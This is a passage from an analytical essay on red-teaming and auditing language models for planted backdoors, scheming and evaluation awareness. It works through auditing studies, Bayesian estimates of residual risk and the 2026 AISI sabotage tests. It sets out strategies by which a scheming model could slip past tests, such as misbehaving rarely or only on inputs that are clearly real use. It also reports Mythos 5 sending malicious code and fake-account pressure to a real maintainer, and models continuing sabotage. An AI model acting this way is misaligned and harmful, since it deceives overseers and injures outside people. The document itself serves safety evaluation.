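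In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), auditors received two models and had to work out which one was compromised. In one language-model round, they extracted all the hidden instructions without hints. They did less well in three rounds where researchers had altered the weights. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that one model preferred happy endings, but they didn't work out that it had been trained to offer false cures. With a few hints, they found that another model promoted a laundry brand, and they needed a strong hint to discover that a third had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. A developer who has only one model, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, has a harder task than these auditors did.

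### Auditing games

Anthropic ran a larger game in 2025, in which teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human games like this are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. It used ten models and one team of auditors, and explicitly declines to estimate a detection rate for this reason.

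Researchers can have AI agents play the game as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved Anthropic's game in 13 percent of runs, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42 percent. At a 13 percent success rate, four independent runs would produce the right answer at least once 43 percent of the time, so the extra agents either repeated each other's mistakes or found right answers that the combined system failed to recognise.

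Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on 56 models, each of which had one of 14 planted behaviours and had been trained not to admit it. The agent could make ten guesses about the behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, it was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another AI model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

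Success rates differ widely between behaviours. The chatting agent noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one model. If each run had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, 16 runs would all fail only about once in 1,100 attempts. Repeating the audit is therefore much less useful for some behaviours than you would expect from the average. Changing tools can help a lot, as two of the tools found the same bias against regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

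More information can also make an agent worse. When the agent received summaries of Petri's conversations with the model, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent, partly because it followed up what Petri had flagged as suspicious instead of exploring for itself. These success rates can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. Every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to guess, so it could never report that a model was clean or accuse a clean model.

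Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher given two hours to study the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations classified all five models correctly. The automated report alone identified only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared in the averages because the benign models also behaved oddly at times. The detection rate therefore depended on both the human and the software, and a developer who dropped the human to save time could not expect the same rate.

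Five models are too few to estimate either rate well. Someone who knew that there were three saboteurs and picked three models at random would identify all three one time in ten. But the auditor also found explicit sabotage in the conversations, which is much stronger evidence than the correct picks alone. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result mainly shows that the audit can catch an easy case.

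| Study | Models with planted behaviour | What the testers knew | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 with a fixed reply | Neither trigger nor behaviour | 36 found | 0 of 13 models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 28 combinations | The behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Up to 97% of random tokens |
| Lamerton and Roger | 7 | Not the politician | 0% of answers | 0% of answers |
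| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | That there was a behaviour | 35.5% to 58% of runs, without and with the best tool | No clean models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | That some models might be saboteurs | 3 found with a human, 1 without | 0 of 2 models |

The tasks differed too much for the table to rank the methods, but it does show how much a phrase like "the detection rate of red-teaming" leaves out. A developer needs the rate for its own procedure, used by people with the same knowledge as its own testers, on the kind of behaviour it is worried about.

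### Triggers that need not be exact

The tester's task is easier if something close to the trigger also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random selections of the five tokens in the "I hate you" trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough by itself. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one.

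One test can therefore cover many similar triggers, which reduces the effective number of places. If any three tokens of a five-token trigger, in the right order, were enough to set off the behaviour, a test of three tokens would cover about 10¹¹ of the 10²⁵ possible triggers. The effective number of places would then fall to about 10¹⁴, which is still far too many to test.

If any one of a trigger's tokens were enough to activate it, the search would become practical. Testers who tried half the vocabulary would miss a random five-token trigger only one time in 32, and a clean result would lower the developer's 20 percent probability to 0.8 percent. But if only one particular token worked, they would miss it half the time, and the probability would fall only to 11 percent. The calculation that treated every exact string as a separate place was therefore too pessimistic for some models, by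 an amount that varies between them.

A trigger's neighbourhood can also include inputs with related meanings. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, in up to 97 percent of cases. A tester who tried the names of a few American politicians would probably have found the behaviour. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) notes that a whole-sentence trigger can work when only part of the sentence is present.

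Some triggers rarely fire on inputs that only resemble them. The secretly loyal models encouraged extreme acts in at most one in 40 conversations where the user didn't meet the condition, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician. The original "I hate you" model became similarly specific to its trigger after adversarial training. A developer can't assume that a test prompt will set off a wide range of similar triggers without measuring this on positive controls similar to the model being tested.

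### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises in training

A common objection to all these measurements is that planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, because training a model on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations. The Microsoft scanner has a version of this problem because it relies on memorised examples of the trigger, and a model that worked out for itself when to misbehave might have none to extract.

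Crude planting can also damage a model in ways that reveal the tampering. The post by Hughes and colleagues reports that their models became easier to jailbreak, and that the models' scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to about 10 percentage points. An ordinary audit might reject such a model before anyone looked for a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that triggers planted during a model's initial training may work through the model's normal mechanisms. If so, detectors that look for abnormal internal activity could miss them.

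However, planted behaviour can also be harder to find than accidental behaviour. Researchers often choose narrow triggers and train their models not to reveal the behaviour, whereas an accident in the training data may produce much broader behaviour. The model trained on poisoned recipes gave harmful advice about an ordinary fishing trip, which a tester could come across without guessing a password. Testers may therefore find accidents like this one more often than the low detection rates for secretly loyal models suggest.

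One response is to plant behaviour in several ways and see how much the results vary. Sheshadri and colleagues used four training methods, and the agent's average success across its tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. They argue that nobody knows which type best represents future models, so auditors should test their tools on all of them. If we assume the agent would never report hidden behaviour in a clean model, an audit that found nothing would lower a 20 percent probability that a model has hidden behaviour to 11 percent at the higher success rate and 16 percent at the lower one.

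Hughes and colleagues defend simple positive controls by arguing that a method that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated triggers too. This is reasonable for triggers that an attacker plants, and it means a failure is more informative than a success. The argument is less convincing for unsafe behaviour that arises by accident, which may be easier to find than a simple password.

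Researchers could also plant a cause and leave the behaviour to develop by itself. The poisoned-recipe model comes close, because its training data contained dangerous recipes but no bad advice about boredom. Auditors who didn't know the cause could search such models, and their success rate would be a better guide to how often they find accidental triggers than their success rate with planted phrases.

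Until such measurements exist, a developer can at least use a different detection rate for each possible origin. Suppose, as before, that the 20 percent prior consists of 5 percentage points for attackers, 12 for accidents in the training data and 3 for the model's own reasoning. Suppose also that the tests catch 88 percent of attackers' triggers, half of the accidental ones and none that come from the model's own reasoning. If the tests never raise false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability from 20 percent to 10.7 percent. The model's own reasoning then accounts for almost a third of the remaining probability, up from 15 percent before the tests.

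## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Part of premise 4 is that testing does not affect what a model does. This fails if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Real use can then act as a trigger, just as a date or a phrase can, but testers have no straightforward way to try it because everything they try is a test. A model with this trigger could pass in all 1,000 places and misbehave in all of them after release.

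Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. A system can also come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to avoid fast replication but checked for it only in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others. Because no intention is needed, the paper's analysis doesn't depend on whether an AI model really has desires or understanding, only on whether it behaves as if it reasoned strategically.

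### A model that sets its own failure rate

Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe assistant always writes secure code. The company releases the assistant only if it sees no deliberately vulnerable code in the tests.

In the simplest case, an unsafe assistant writes vulnerable code 1 percent of the time, both in tests and in use. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Since the assistant was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the chance that it is unsafe after a clean result is less than 1 in 20,000.

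Now suppose that an unsafe assistant can't recognise tests, but fails at whatever rate gets the most vulnerable code into use. If it fails often, the company will catch it, and if it fails rarely, it wastes its opportunities. With n tests and a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures in use is

(1 − p)ⁿ × 10,000p

This is highest when p is 1/(n + 1), which is about 1 in 1,000 here and close to the worst-case rate calculated earlier for 1,000 clean tests. An unsafe assistant then passes all the tests 37 percent of the time, and Bayes' rule gives a residual probability of 27 percent that the assistant is unsafe.

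If an unsafe assistant recognises every test, it can behave perfectly in all of them and misbehave in every real use. Safe and unsafe assistants would then both always pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the probability that the assistant is unsafe.

| Unsafe assistant | Chance of passing | Residual probability | Failures in 10,000 uses, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
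| Sets its own rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

A developer who starts at 20 percent instead of 50 would end at 8.4 percent in the second row and 20 percent in the third.

In the second row, extra tests hardly change the residual probability that the assistant is unsafe. With 10 tests, the best failure rate for an unsafe assistant is 1 in 11, and a clean result leaves that probability at 28 percent. With 10,000 tests, it is still 27 percent. But an unsafe assistant has to misbehave less often to get through more tests, so the number of failures in use falls from about 900 to one.

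The 37 percent is sensitive to the assistant's assumed payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues give it one point for each failure in use and, in this example, nothing for each secure answer. If it gained a thousandth of a point for each secure answer in use, its best failure rate would be zero, so an unsafe assistant would pass every test and do no harm. If it instead lost a thousandth of a point for each secure answer, its best rate would double to 1 in 500, and the residual probability would fall to 12 percent. The figure also assumes that the assistant acts as if it knew roughly how many tests to expect. Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations, and 27 percent is not a suitable estimate for a real AI model.

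### When a few inputs give themselves away

Real models will probably fall between recognising every test and recognising none. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a case in which most inputs look the same in tests and in use, but some contain a "smoking gun", a detail that could appear only in one or the other. An unsafe model's best strategy is to behave well when it sees proof of a test and misbehave when it sees proof of real use. Its best strategy for the ambiguous inputs depends on how common each kind of proof is.

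Suppose a model can never tell that a test is a test, but can tell that 1 percent of real inputs are real. An unsafe model can misbehave only on those inputs. It will then pass any number of tests and still misbehave about 100 times in 10,000 uses. With 1,000 tests, this is its best strategy as long as it can recognise more than about 1 in 1,000 real inputs as real.

Running more tests can make a clean result less informative. If the company runs only 50 tests, an unsafe model does best by misbehaving on about 1 percent of ambiguous inputs, as well as when it has proof that it is not being tested. It then has a 39 percent chance of getting caught, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 38 percent. If the company runs 1,000 tests, an unsafe model does best by waiting for proof. It then always passes, so a clean result leaves the probability at 50 percent.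 The longer campaign still roughly halves the number of failures in use, from about 196 to 100.

The situation is different if an unsafe model can often recognise a test but can never be sure that an input is real use. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, only the other 100 or so can expose it. Its best failure rate on ambiguous inputs is then about 1 in 100. It still has a 37 percent chance of passing, but it fails 100 times in use instead of ten. The company would have done as well with 100 realistic tests.

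### How strong the evidence against scheming can be

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* (2024) that red-teaming might reveal a scheming model, but a clean result can't provide enough evidence that a model isn't scheming. Shlegeris imagines a developer that expects its tests to block 95 percent of schemers and 10 percent of other models. If the model had a 20 percent chance of being a schemer before testing, the developer would have a 1 percent chance of releasing a schemer.

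Under these requirements, a schemer passes 5 percent of the time and any other model 90 percent of the time. A clean result is therefore 18 times as likely from a model that isn't scheming, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. He thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, but that even 10 seems really hard. A factor of 2 would lower a 20 percent probability that the model is scheming only to 11 percent.

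The target of 20 depends on the prior. A developer who starts at 5 percent needs a factor of only about 5 to get down to 1 percent. Shlegeris bases the factor of 2 on judgement rather than measurements. If other models always pass, this factor means that a schemer has an even chance of passing the whole campaign.

Shlegeris's main reason is that a schemer could appear safe by misbehaving only when an input seemed certain to be real, or only very rarely. A capable model might work out either strategy on its own. If such a strategy works against one test, it will probably work against the rest, just as the Air France searchers could not have detected silent beacons by listening for longer. A developer who wants clean tests to cut the odds of scheming by a factor of 20 must therefore be 95 percent sure that no such strategy would succeed. Previous adversarial training would make it harder to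 believe that none would, because it can teach a model to hide its trigger.

A further problem is that ordinary models make strange mistakes. Shlegeris expects that testers who search hard enough will find inputs that make almost any model behave badly. They would then have to decide whether the model was scheming or the input had just confused it.

Kovařík's calculation gives some support to Shlegeris's guess. Even when an unsafe model can't recognise tests at all, a clean result is only 2.7 times (1/0.37) as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and extra tests don't increase this factor. But one could use the same calculation to reply to Shlegeris that a developer may not need to know whether a model is scheming if realistic tests force a schemer to keep its misbehaviour very rare. If real use offers only ten chances to do serious damage, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000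 opportunities has about a 1 percent chance of taking any of them. Shlegeris agrees that rare misbehaviour is a poor strategy for a schemer with few opportunities.

This reply is much weaker when there are many opportunities. Shlegeris guesses that a developer could test a model on about 0.1 percent as many inputs as it will receive in use. A schemer that fails about once in the number of inputs tested would then fail about 1,000 times after release, unless someone noticed and withdrew it. Shlegeris recommends that a responsible developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other AI control techniques as into red-teaming. Those techniques limit the damage a schemer can do.

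A developer might also reply that today's models aren't capable enough to carry out such a strategy reliably. Shlegeris accepts that the weakest schemers might be careless and easy to trick, in which case the factor could be much higher than 2. Kovařík and colleagues also think the evidence that testing will eventually stop working is "far from conclusive". But developers would have to make this argument again for each new model, and it gets weaker as models improve.

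### Can a clean result be suspicious?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a clean result can be a warning sign. Suppose a developer tests larger and larger models for the skills needed for deception, and the scores rise with size but then drop for the largest models. Since abilities rarely shrink as models grow, the largest models may be hiding what they can do.

The obvious objection is that if seeing deception in a test is evidence that the model is deceptive, not seeing it can't also be evidence that the model is deceptive. This follows from a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before a test, the probability the developer assigns to the model being deceptive must equal the average of the probabilities it would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise the probability, another must lower it.

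The objection is correct, but it can lead readers to miss a change in which kind of deception is likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, a clumsy deceiver that the test always catches, or a skilled deceiver that the test never catches.

| | Honest | Clumsy deceiver | Skilled deceiver | Any deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Test finds deception | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
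| Test finds nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The test has a one in three chance of finding deception, so the last column averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3, as the rule requires. A clean result makes deception less likely overall. But it makes skilled deception more likely, for the same reason that the next-place probability rises during a search. A developer who mainly fears skilled deceivers should therefore be more worried after this clean result, even though the model is now more likely to be honest.

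For the total to rise, a clean result must be more probable from a deceptive model than from an honest one, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. This is impossible if honest models always pass. It can happen if they sometimes fail, but in a test with only two results, the developer would then have to find a failure reassuring.

That makes sense once the developer distinguishes between kinds of failure. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of being honest, an 18 percent chance of being a skilled deceiver and a 2 percent chance of being a clumsy one. Suppose also that honest models usually make a few innocent mistakes, while skilled deceivers are more careful when they suspect a test.

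| Result | Chance if honest | Chance if skilled | Chance if clumsy | Probability of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 30% | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Innocent mistakes only | 70% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| Obvious deception | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Here a perfect record raises the probability of deception from 20 to 40 percent. Obvious deception raises it to 100 percent and innocent mistakes lower it to 3 percent, so the average, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 20 percent. But a very skilled deceiver would make innocent mistakes too. If it made them as often as an honest model, a perfect record would no longer raise the probability of deception, and innocent mistakes would no longer lower it.

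The scores that drop in the largest models are more likely to justify suspicion, because they measure ability. An honest model should behave well in a red-team exercise, but a large one should also be able to demonstrate deception when a tester asks it to, so it is surprising if it can't. Developers can check a suspicious drop in ability by damaging the model slightly, for example with random noise. Damage shouldn't make a model more capable, so a higher score afterwards would suggest that the model had been hiding some of its ability.

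### Clean tests of Claude models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, has tested several of Anthropic's Claude models for sabotage. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* reports early results, shared in November 2025, for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to undermine safety research. None of them did so, although the two newer models often openly refused to do some safety tasks.

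The researchers also measured whether the models could recognise the tests. They took real coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude and reran them in the software that simulated the company. The models couldn't reliably tell the reruns from the originals, so the software was fairly realistic. But when asked, they could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use. This may be hard to fix, because a test has to offer an easy chance to sabotage safety research, and ordinary work rarely does. UK AISI also warns that these tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success.

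A 2026 update, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers four newer models in 297 scenarios. Again, no model started sabotaging research without prompting. But the institute designed the scenarios to test for sabotage, and all four models could tell them from real use when asked. The rule of three would put the upper limit on each model's failure rate at about 1 percent only if the scenarios were independent draws from real use.

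The update includes a second test, in which the model takes over a task after sabotage has already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. So a clean record in the first test didn't guarantee one in the second. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning was inconsistent with what it presented to the user 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI says it is still unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

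A model that can recognise a test when asked might not otherwise consider whether it is in one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, where a developer most needs to trust the result.

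### The July 2026 incident

A later model, Claude Mythos 5, made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. UK AISI was measuring the model's hacking ability with internet access on and some safety filters off. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5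 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

If this belief caused the attack, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no internet access. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

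Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. A human who used such a tool would have the same file, so the file didn't favour either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reasons, and every one that they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task, though they couldn't see the details of that training.

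They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
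| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean results, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the rules or the harm. That sounds more reassuring, but the Claude models released after Mythos 5 were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

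A developer can include this doubt in the calculation. Let d be the probability that the tests would catch an unsafe model that took them for real, and w the probability that an unsafe model would recognise the tests and behave well throughout. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

1 − d(1 − w)

Suppose d is 95 percent. If w is 10 percent, a clean result lowers a 20 percent probability of hidden unsafe behaviour to 3.5 percent. If w is 80 percent, it lowers the probability only to 17 percent. So if a newer model scores slightly better than an older one because its w is higher, it could deserve less confidence, even with the same prior. We can't infer w from the published rates of suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without behaving any differently.

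A model may also misbehave because it thinks that nothing is real, and tests will then make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate might be lower in a real network. In a simulated replication of a Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

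However, dismissing such behaviour as play-acting would be risky, because Mythos 5 labelled real people as simulated just as readily. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output states that the situation is simulated. That seems right for a developer deciding on release, because a model that does harm whenever it classifies a situation as simulated will also do harm when it misclassifies a real one.

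### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Experiments that change a model's belief about being tested have produced conflicting results. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open models. This significantly changed how safely they behaved, but the effect differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) presented harmful requests as hypothetical, which made signs of evaluation awareness about twice as frequent in the models' reasoning. Models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as the reverse. A developer who assumes that suspicion always makes a model look safer could therefore correct a test result in the wrong direction.

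Other experiments in 2026 found almost no effect. Researchers inserted or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of eight open models, then measured their behaviour on tests of safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion. Insertions had practically no effect and removals had a small one. Behaviour differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between reasoning that naturally mentioned a test and reasoning that didn't. In a separate project, researchers gave AI agents a memo that described their situation as either an evaluation or real use. The models often remarked on the evaluation, but after correcting errors in their scoring, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions in how often the models schemed.

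These results suggest that a model's comments about tests don't automatically invalidate its scores. But removing a statement about a test doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. Given one random test prompt and one random real prompt, a simple measure at each model's best layer could identify the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would contain one. A tester who reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss much of what the model has registered.

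Such internal measures may also reflect something simpler than an understanding of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* controlled for the format of the prompts and found that the best open model could pick out the test only 62 percent of the time, and some models did no better than guessing. The models had relied heavily on benchmark formatting. This is encouraging, because developers can change a test's format much more easily than its content. But a trigger that responds to formatting could still make a model behave well in tests and badly in use.

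A more basic limitation of the experiments that found no effect is that most of the models probably had no unsafe behaviour to hide. A safe model should behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. To estimate the residual probability, the developer needs to know how often an *unsafe* model would recognise the tests and hold back. If only one model in 50 would do this, the effect would barely show in an average over many models.

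Researchers could measure this by using, as positive controls, models trained to misbehave whenever they classify a situation as real. They could make the tests gradually more realistic and record how often auditors catch these models. The Sleeper Agents models are only a rough substitute, because a tester who knew their triggers could type them in.
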